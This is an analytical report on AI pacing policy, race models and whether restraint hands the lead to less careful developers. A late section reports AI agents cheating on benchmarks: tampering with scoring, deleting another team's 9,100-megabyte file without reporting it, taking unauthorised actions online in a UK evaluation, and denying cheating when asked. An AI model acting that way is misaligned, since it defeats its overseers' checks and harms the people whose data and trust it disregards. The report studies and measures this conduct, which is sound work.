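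Parrack adds that haste also causes setbacks. By the autumn of 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevents such setbacks, a coalition that slows down loses less of its lead than the length of the slowdown suggests. But the slowdown then also delays AI development less, which reduces its benefit.

The burst of progress after a pause may be dangerous in itself. Gan assumes that each advance carries the same danger whether it takes a month or a week. If faster advances are more dangerous, catching up could undo part of the pause's benefit. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left idle under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended.

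### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced two measures that would slow its own AI development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company is delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and improve alignment. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the second measure, a 14-day waiting period before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. This period may lengthen over time. For everyone else, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. He continues to reject a complete stop as "both infeasible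 and undesirable".

A day later, the AI Futures Project published estimates of the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which gives the median delay to two milestones. One is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The other is top-expert-dominating AI, the end point of Gan's scenario. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model separately for a further milestone, superintelligence.

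| Waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert-dominating AI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The six-week training delay does much less. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he suspects that the model slightly understates the effect. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which an AI model learns from a large body of data, while Anthropic's other research continues. When the run starts, the company can use any better methods it found in the meantime.

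The waiting periods also cause less delay than one might expect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The delay grows over time because each generation of models arrives a little late and so starts work on the next one late. Even the longer waiting period provides much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from pacing. That estimate is generous, since it assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

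These figures also apply to the whole world only if no other developer reaches the same capabilities first. If only Anthropic waits, they describe the delay to Anthropic's models, and the world's delay cannot exceed Anthropic's lead over its closest rival. Lifland does see another benefit in the 14-day version, because it lets a company practise the technique before having to rely on it.

The AI Futures Project's model simulates recursive self-improvement, with computing power growing along a fixed path. One important input is "research taste", the judgment needed to choose and interpret experiments. The model is open for others to use, and Gould and Bostock used it to get results of a similar size, but they did not test its assumptions. The AI Futures Project also wants a much stronger slowdown, which gives it some reason to be unimpressed by a weak one.

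Small changes to those assumptions shift the dates considerably. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result will be useful in the real world, because that is hard to measure and so hard to train. With that change alone, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month difference is four times the longest delay in the table for that milestone. Gan notes that the AI Futures model's median forecasts for the time from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI run from 9 to 18 months, while the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years. The figures are much more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

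It is also uncertain how much of the recent speed-up comes from AI. METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80 per cent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below 50 per cent, arguing that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more computing power for experiments. If Tadepalli is right, keeping the newest model from researchers would slow them less than METR's figure suggests, and limiting their computing power would slow them more.

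In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15 per cent of their computing power for research that makes models more capable. The rest would serve customers or support safety work. Companies would log how they use their chips, and auditors would check the logs. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would add a year before the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI research automates itself and accelerates. The same group puts the American lead at only four to eight months, so a cap on American companies alone would gain the full year only if outsiders also slowed down. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) later rated caps as similar to waiting periods or slightly better. They favour combining the two, because a cap works immediately and a waiting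 period has more effect later.

### Delaying a release

In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software first. In June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Decoder described as the first public model in the Mythos class. The public therefore got access to this class of model about two months after the selected organisations did.

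A restricted release can reduce misuse by giving defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. That benefit lasts only until a developer outside the coalition releases a comparable model. A restricted release doesn't delay development, though, because the company can still use the model to build the next one. The model may also escape from a test environment even if nobody outside the company can use it. Restricting release therefore does little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

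Withholding a model may slow developers outside the coalition and lengthen the coalition's lead, because they can't distil a model they have no access to. The developer that withholds it loses sales but doesn't have to slow its own research.

By contrast, a waiting period like Anthropic's restricts its developer's use of a model in research but need not affect sales. If a company sold the model during those 14 days, its rivals could use it in their own research before the company did. Rivals would lose that advantage if the wait also applied to outside customers, or if every serious competitor followed the same rule.

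### What the extra time has to achieve

A delay lowers the risk only if people use it to make later systems safer, and it can sometimes raise the risk. Gan divides the hazard into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a certain capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard is the danger of building a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capabilities advance. A slower developer takes the same steps but spends longer with each model, so without progress in safety its total risk rises. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

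An early pause does slightly better even then. A year-long pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because the first model is not very dangerous and the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly. If the pause starts after about month 13, the model in use is already so dangerous that pausing adds more risk than the later speedup removes.

The gains from delay are much larger if safety research works, but nobody has measured how productive that research is. Gan chose the assumed rate to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that a year's pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. At that rate, a year of research cuts later danger by nearly two thirds. Other starting estimates of the probability of catastrophe are far lower, such as medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers.

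In Gan's model, the probability also depends on how the lab uses the year. If the lab gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, the probability is about 57 per cent. If it moves the idle research chips into safety work and afterwards repeats its original path, the probability falls to 15 per cent. Both pauses last equally long and use up the same amount of lead, and an agreement that bans only capability research would allow either.

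A coalition's lead may still be too short for it to gain the safety knowledge it needs. Gan considers limiting the monthly hazard to about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies. To keep the final model under that limit, researchers would have to halve its danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17 months even if the lab did nothing else. With a year's delay, the lab has 30 months, so it cannot meet the limit if research is only half as productive as assumed. With a six-month lead, it has 24 months, and research would have to be nearly three quarters as productive as assumed. A coalition with a short lead therefore needs more confidence in its safety research before it can promise to stay under such a limit.

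The timing of a pause also matters. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to stop is at the very beginning. But later models may make better research subjects, and some early findings may not apply to them. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best starting point moves to month 9. Waiting until then improves the result by only about three percentage points over an immediate pause, while a pause in the last two months or so makes things worse. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors adjustable limits, such as caps that rise at a variable rate, over an absolute pause, because nobody can tell in advance when extra time will be most valuable.

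Some safety work requires no delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), a companion paper, considers a lab that takes extra computing power for safety from its customers and leaves capability research alone. In the main scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. Customers get worse service, but the coalition keeps its full lead, so developers who are only weeks ahead of an outsider could begin with this approach.

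People who agree that time is valuable still disagree about how much is enough. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful operation and moderate caution will be enough, and Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than any lead could provide. Larsen and Dean expect even the year gained by their own cap would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to establish a more durable regime, such as an international agreement. By that standard, a year that produced better alignment methods but no wider agreement would mostly have postponed the danger.

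## How outsiders respond when others slow down

When a coalition slows down, a developer outside it can respond in three ways. It can speed up, because it now has a better chance of taking the lead. It can hold its pace, as simple estimates of delay assume. Or it can slow down too, because a slower rival is less of a threat.

Leakage is the share of a coalition's risk reduction that outsiders undo by speeding up in response. Suppose a slowdown would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent if outsiders held their pace. If they speed up and the risk falls only to 9 per cent, leakage is 50 per cent. If leakage exceeds 100 per cent, the slowdown increases the risk. If outsiders slow down too, leakage is negative, and the risk falls by more than it would from the coalition's restraint alone.

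### Leakage in pollution and in AI

Environmental economists studied this problem first. In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) analysed a country that cuts a globally harmful pollutant on its own. The cut reduces the harm to other countries, which then have less reason to limit their own emissions and so emit more. Total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut, or even rise.

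In *Free trade and global warming*, Copeland and Taylor (2005) split a country's response to cuts elsewhere into free riding, a substitution effect and an income effect. Free riding is the response Hoel described. The substitution effect is carbon leakage in the narrow sense, where dirty production moves to countries with looser rules. The income effect arises because a country's real income affects how much it will pay for a clean environment.

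A developer outside the agreement may take more risks because its rivals' care has made the world safer. Customers and staff may also move to it from the coalition. It could spend the extra income from those customers on safety work or on more chips.

But AI developers compete for customers, investment and perhaps lasting dominance, whereas countries gain no such advantage from emitting first. A rival's restraint therefore changes an outsider's chance of winning as well as the danger it faces. Under the frontier rule, an outsider's extra speed adds no risk until it takes the lead. Even a selfish outsider also has some reason to be careful, because an AI catastrophe would destroy what it hopes to win. The pollution models can't show whether leakage in AI is positive or negative, so economists have modelled the race itself.

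### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the starting point for later work on AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s; otherwise it causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

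If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. If three of the five agree to act as one team, three competitors remain and the risk falls to 67 per cent, even though two teams stayed out. With two teams, halving the enmity (e) also removes the risk altogether.

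When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a smaller lead therefore takes fewer precautions, in order to stay ahead. With enmity at 1, a lead of half a point means a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and a lead of a quarter of a point means a 75 per cent risk. A coalition that uses up its lead by slowing down early may therefore have less room for caution at the finish.

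Surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when teams have more information. In the example with two teams, publishing every team's capability raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. But the teams in this model choose only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's carelessness or reward its restraint.

### A race for a prize

Gan's model of November 2026 quantifies the pressure to race. In it, three identical labs each devote a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research and divide the rest between serving customers and capability research. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power goes to capability research, and keeps to that share from automated coding to top-expert-dominating AI. As before, this progression takes 18 months if the share is one half.

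If no lab causes a catastrophe, all three keep their businesses, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth as much as the three businesses combined. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

A lab that considers waiting one more month has to weigh a safer world against a later payoff and worse odds. Let V be the amount by which total hazard over the whole period falls if all three labs wait a month. A lab that waits alone achieves only a third of that, because its own work causes only a third of the hazard, but it bears the whole cost of its delay. It ignores the benefit to the two other labs. It therefore accepts the month only if

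V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). The first term comes to 0.75 per cent and the second to 7.5 per cent, so a lab waits only if the month would cut the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, all three wait together, nobody's odds get worse, and the industry counts the whole benefit. Waiting is then worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25 per cent, a bar 33 times lower.

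When the labs race, each puts 50 per cent of its computing power into capability research, they finish in 18 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule that suits the labs best, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk is 5.8 per cent, or 4.1 per cent if every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety. This rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. A milder common rule that delays the final system by no more than a year lowers the risk only to 47 per cent.

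The race is this fast only because speed helps a lab win the prize and each lab ignores part of the hazard it causes, and these two effects reinforce each other. If speed did not affect who won the prize, the labs would spend 0.33 per cent on capability research and the risk would be 12 per cent. If speed still affected who won but each lab counted all the hazard it caused, they would spend 3.1 per cent and the risk would be 33 per cent.

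These figures describe a scenario and are not evidence of how dangerous the real race is. The 18 months and the 75 per cent again come from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would race at 50 per cent. Nobody has measured κ, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If a head start is worth half as much, the labs spend 8 per cent on capability research and the risk is 49 per cent. If it is worth twice as much, they spend 95 per cent and the risk is 81 per cent.

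### When one developer slows down alone

The model is most useful here for working out what happens when one lab restrains itself and the other two respond in their own interest. Gan calculated this for three levels of restraint, all starting from a race at 50 per cent with a 75 per cent risk.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' share in response | Risk if one lab restrains itself | Risk if all three do | Part of the common rule's benefit that one lab achieves |
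|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

In all three cases the rivals slow down, so leakage is negative. If they had stayed at 50 per cent while the first lab almost stopped, the risk would have been about 61 per cent. Their slowdown lowers it to 57 per cent, which makes leakage roughly minus 30 per cent.

The rivals slow down because the restrained lab now has almost no chance of winning. It would finish in month 69 and they would finish in about month 20, so each rival has nearly an even chance. A lab with those odds has more to lose in a catastrophe than one with a one-in-three chance, and it gains less from extra speed relative to what it could lose.

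That response is not guaranteed. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the ratio of the prize to one lab's ordinary business. With N labs, rivals slow down if the ratio is above N(N − 2) and speed up if it is below. With three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the ratio in Gan's main scenario, so a slight slowdown by one lab does not change its rivals' speed. The threshold rises to 8 with four labs and 15 with five. A slight slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more labs, unless the prize is enormous.

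Even when its rivals also slow down, one lab's restraint delays the final system by only about two months, from month 18 to month 20. The risk still falls by 18 percentage points, mainly because Gan adds up the three labs' hazards, and one of these has nearly disappeared. If only the most advanced labs mattered and the rivals responded the same way, the risk would fall from 75 to about 70 per cent.

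Gan gives no figures for a coalition of two labs with one outsider, but solving the same equations with both members at 0.06 per cent puts the outsider's best choice at about 4 per cent and the total risk between 15 and 20 per cent. The outsider would be almost three years ahead and would probably win without hurrying. The total risk is far lower than one lab achieves alone, which suggests that the second member of a coalition can matter more than the first.

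But it requires the outsider to be sure the other two will keep their promise. At the common rule's pace, each lab would gain by speeding up again, so Gan expects labs to break a voluntary pledge.

The outsider also has to believe the risk is high before it will slow down. All the labs in the model accept the same estimate of the risk. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, discounting and the ignored hazard are enough to make labs race at more than half their computing power, even when speed has no effect on who wins the prize. An outsider whose estimate matched the median of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers would have little reason to slow down because others had.

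### Safety audits and open publication

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026 and finds that the Accord does not slow the race. Its four layers of controls and audits leave every company free to choose its own speed, so each gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change that incentive.

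The Accord can still lower the risk by making companies do more for safety. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their computing power, leaving less for customers. Labs also speed up if audits make safety research more productive. If the same effort produced a quarter more safety knowledge, the risk would be 63 per cent at an unchanged pace, but 66 per cent after the labs sped up. Across the cases Gan tested, speeding up cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the improvement.

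This is a kind of leakage among the coalition's own members, and it partly contradicts the idea that practice commitments are safe from competitive responses. But it doesn't cancel the benefit, since a fall of 21 percentage points is still larger than the 18 that one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. Gan's model also treats safety as a quantity of research, so it leaves out an auditor's role in finding dangerous faults and getting the company to fix them.

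Full open publication has a much stronger effect in the model. If every lab immediately published its capabilities findings, none could get ahead, so working faster would no longer improve a lab's odds. Each lab's research would also advance all three labs equally, so each lab would take into account all the hazard it added. The labs would then voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule.

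Gan presents this as an ideal case. A delay in publication gives the publishing lab a head start, keeping research private restores the competition, and foreign rivals can read the findings too. Gan models restraint between countries separately. With a partial coalition, an outsider could also use everything the members published, keep its own findings secret and move ahead of them.

Several of the model's simplifications affect how far its results apply to real outsiders. The labs are identical, so none starts ahead or behind. The model leaves out income from customers, which could make restraint cheaper at first and more expensive later. Most importantly, each lab fixes its research share for the whole race and cannot react when a rival changes course.

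### Two firms that watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a more hopeful result with firms that can react. In its model, two firms see each other's capabilities and can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. Danger arises only beyond the point that safety research has reached, so firms run no risk if they are pacing, which means moving at exactly speed g. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the lower rate β.

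A firm that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If a firm races while its rival's path stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. If both race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace, because the rival's progress offsets part of the gain. The firms' choices depend on how these gains compare with the hazard that racing creates.

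| Hazard from racing | Stable outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Even when both race, each earns more than when both pace |
| Between the two values | Racing or pacing | Both do better if both pace, but racing is the best answer to a rival that always races |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Slowing down pays at times even against a rival that always races |

An outcome is stable here if neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the dividing lines are at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience each lower both lines, which makes pacing easier to sustain.

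In the middle region, the leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If the follower will start pacing once it draws level, the leader does best to wait. If the follower will keep racing, a temporary slowdown earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is only 1.5 per cent, but a firm that cares solely about profit would still reject the slowdown.

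In the pacing outcome, the firm that is behind races at full speed until it draws level, and the leader lets it. The follower adds no danger in this model while it is behind, so its rush to close the gap doesn't show that the leader's restraint has failed. That depends on what happens once the two are level. However, the leader gives up its entire lead to reach this outcome, and if safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger.

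Hidden progress makes a slowdown harder to sustain. A company often uses a new model internally before releasing it, so a rival learns late that the company has sped up. If the slowed pace is a fraction g of full speed and the rival takes time L to find out, a company that secretly races gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can respond. If g is one half and the company races secretly for six months, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, which it keeps even if the rival then races too.

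When racing is safe enough to be profitable for both firms, no amount of openness produces pacing. When the danger is moderate, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough, and when the danger is very high, it can survive any delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release. They would then be useful for an agreement on pace as well as one on practices.

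This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. But teams that choose only once can use the information only to work out how much safety they have to give up, while firms that interact repeatedly can use it to catch a rival that has broken the agreement. An evaluator might avoid most of the harm by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its models are.

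### Why the models disagree

Gan concludes that a slowdown needs a rule that binds every lab, while *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that selfish firms can sometimes manage without one. Most of the disagreement comes from whether firms can respond. When one of Gan's labs breaks a pledge, the others carry on as they were, so it keeps everything it gains. In the two-firm model, the rival can start racing as soon as it notices, and the prospect of that race can deter a firm from breaking ranks. (Whether developers could turn this threat into an explicit promise is a separate question, about commitments that bind only if rivals join.)

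The models also treat danger and profit differently. Gan adds up the labs' hazards instead of using the frontier rule, and assumes that even slow progress carries some risk, while the two-firm model has a speed at which the risk is zero. Gan's labs compete for one large prize at the end. In the two-firm model, both firms earn profits continuously, even the one that is behind. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race. That choice is reasonable for estimating how much a common rule would achieve, but it means the model can't be used to show whether racing was inevitable.

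The outlook is much worse in a third model, from Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). The loser of the race gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe caused by one player hurts both equally. A player that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes, so the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against waiting and deploying, and cancels out. Making the catastrophe worse therefore doesn't deter the players, and it widens the range of conditions in which they deploy a system they expect to do more harm than good. Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

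Tan and the two-firm model differ mainly on whether holding back can prevent the catastrophe. If a rival will certainly deploy a dangerous system within weeks, Tan's reasoning holds and an outsider gains no safety from restraint. If the leader's own system is the main danger, or if the rival will stop when it draws level, restraint reduces the risk to the firm that holds back. Tan accepts that cooperation can be stable in models where the players choose before the race begins, but assumes that the rival will now accelerate by default.

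Real AI companies fit none of these models exactly. They see the AI systems their rivals release within days and often change their plans, which supports the assumption that firms react. But there are more than two of them, they hide their internal systems for months, and they disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The safest conclusion from the theory is that outsiders are most likely to slow down if they can see the coalition's restraint, take the danger seriously and expect to make a decent profit without winning the race.

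### How people behave in a laboratory race

Real people may not calculate the way these models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them, each playing a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose simultaneously between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

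The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied for first shared it. A winner could then lose all earnings from the race, with a probability proportional to the share of their choices that were unsafe. The maximum probability was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. They chose unsafe development 58 per cent of the time. The data supported neither of the two hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent barely changed behaviour (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). People's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict how often they chose unsafe development. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of only 10 per cent, and this group did behave less safely,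 by about a third of a standard deviation.

The other findings come from exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. This multiplied the odds by about 2.3, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The link was much weaker in the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. For players who had just chosen safe development, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds by about a third, an effect that narrowly missed statistical significance.

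The effect in the paper's title is even less certain. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. (A player falls one step behind by choosing safe development twice while the opponent chooses unsafe.) This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded the player's first choice. In simpler analyses that did not separate players by the choices just made, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose unsafe development. The experiment therefore suggests but does not establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

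The experiment also differs from the situation of a coalition and an outsider because a player's recklessness put only that player's own earnings at risk. Players did not have to weigh a disaster that would hit both of them, and they could not make agreements. Only a pound or two was at stake, so the results are better evidence about how people react instinctively in a competition than about how a company's board makes decisions.

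In a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the same game. In the first five rounds, seven models chose unsafe development at rates ranging from 17 to 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. Being behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 33 per cent of its decisions when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. After the researchers told it to play an executive with a high tolerance for risk, those rates changed to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading. An audit found that another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recite the rules but usually lost track of the state of the race, so these results are weak evidence of how companies would behave.

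The experiment and the two-firm model both suggest that an outsider trailing the coalition will keep trying to catch up, and perhaps take more risks to do so. Visible restraint by the leaders may reduce this tendency, because people tended to respond to safe choices with safe choices. In Gan's model, an outsider that has taken the lead eases off once its rivals are too far behind to threaten it, and the experiment weakly suggests the same behaviour after both sides have played safe. But a leading outsider whose rivals are only weeks behind still faces a threat, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead makes a developer cut corners.

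## Whether restraint hands the lead to less careful developers

When a coalition slows down and outsiders do not, an outsider may take the lead. Critics of partial agreements think this would leave the world worse off than having no agreement at all. Their argument has four premises:

1. The coalition's members are more careful than the outsiders.
2. Restraint costs the members their position at the frontier.
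3. Whoever leads has great influence on how AI development turns out.
4. The harm from losing that influence outweighs the benefit of the time gained.

All four have to hold. A slowdown does no damage of this kind if the members keep their lead, or if they lose it to an equally careful rival.

The argument is older than any of the present coalitions. In the 2023 essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, warned that a pause would push research into countries with looser rules and leave alignment researchers without new models to learn from. Belrose was writing about a hypothetical pause, but since the summer of 2026 there have been real, though short, pauses to examine.

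### Two camps with the same conclusion

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence and people trying to build it both use versions of this argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which favors a halt, concludes that one "must extend to all countries" to be effective. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

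The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes how outsiders could undermine such a halt in the meantime. Few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who moved to a country outside the agreement could greatly strengthen that country's programme. Companies there would avoid the costs of compliance and could undercut the members' companies, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out. A country that expected to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it might rush to build it. If the members doubted they could stop that country, they might abandon the agreement and race too.

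Even so, the team calls partial adoption "not a deal-breaker" for a coalition that controls the supply of chips. Members would offer access to computing clusters, for permitted uses, to countries that joined, and would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out. They would also bar their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere. A pledge among companies gives them none of these powers, so the team's warnings apply to it in full.

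Some developers conclude that they must keep up. *The Checklist*, an older post by an Anthropic researcher, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. For the early period it describes, it calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints that could be very demanding. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him.

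The developers think a good outcome is more likely if a careful company leads, while MIRI thinks nobody, however careful, can safely build superintelligence with present methods. If MIRI is right, a coalition loses little when it loses its lead, and the trouble with a six-month partial halt is that it is far too short to solve the safety problem. A company therefore can't use MIRI's pessimism to justify racing on the grounds that it is more careful than its rivals.

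### Whether members are more careful

Most safety figures for AI models come from their developers, which makes comparison difficult. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched an independent source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which is a public record of the company's own tests. It includes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

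The table gives results for six of the 20 models. Some of these results come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
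| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All four developers signed both the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord, so knowing that a company signed tells us very little about how its models behave. The cheating rates of the two Google models differ almost eightfold. Open models from Nvidia, which signed the Accord, and from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot also had some of the highest rates, but Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more than any of these open models.

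The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only two companies that signed all four joint documents of 2023 to 2026. That fits the idea that the most committed developers are also the most careful. But the benchmark measures only how finished models behave, not how well a company guards its model weights, how it contains models still in training, or whether it would stop when something went wrong.

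The record of the same two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, looks much worse on containment. OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a British government evaluation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. These incidents are poor evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than others, because a company that lets outsiders test its models and publishes what goes wrong will have more known failures than one that does neither. But they do show that joining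 every coalition does not guarantee that a company will be careful.

Whether a slowdown hands the lead to a less careful developer also depends on who is next in line. If OpenAI stopped alone and Anthropic took its place, there would be little cause for concern, judging by Gray Swan's figures. There would be more if both stopped and the lead passed to xAI, a less careful developer that also signed the Accord. If all the signatories stopped, the lead would probably pass to a Chinese developer. The results for Z.ai and Moonshot are concerning, though some of the companies they would replace did no better.

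### What developers lost when they stopped

Several developers have held back a model or paused training for safety reasons, without waiting for rivals to agree.

| Developer and date | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | release of the first Claude | about six months |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | one stage of training for its latest models | two weeks, longer for its largest run |
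| Anthropic, summer 2026 | training of unreleased models | several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 25 September 2026 | training of its most advanced models | four weeks at most |
| OpenAI, 28 September 2026 | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled |

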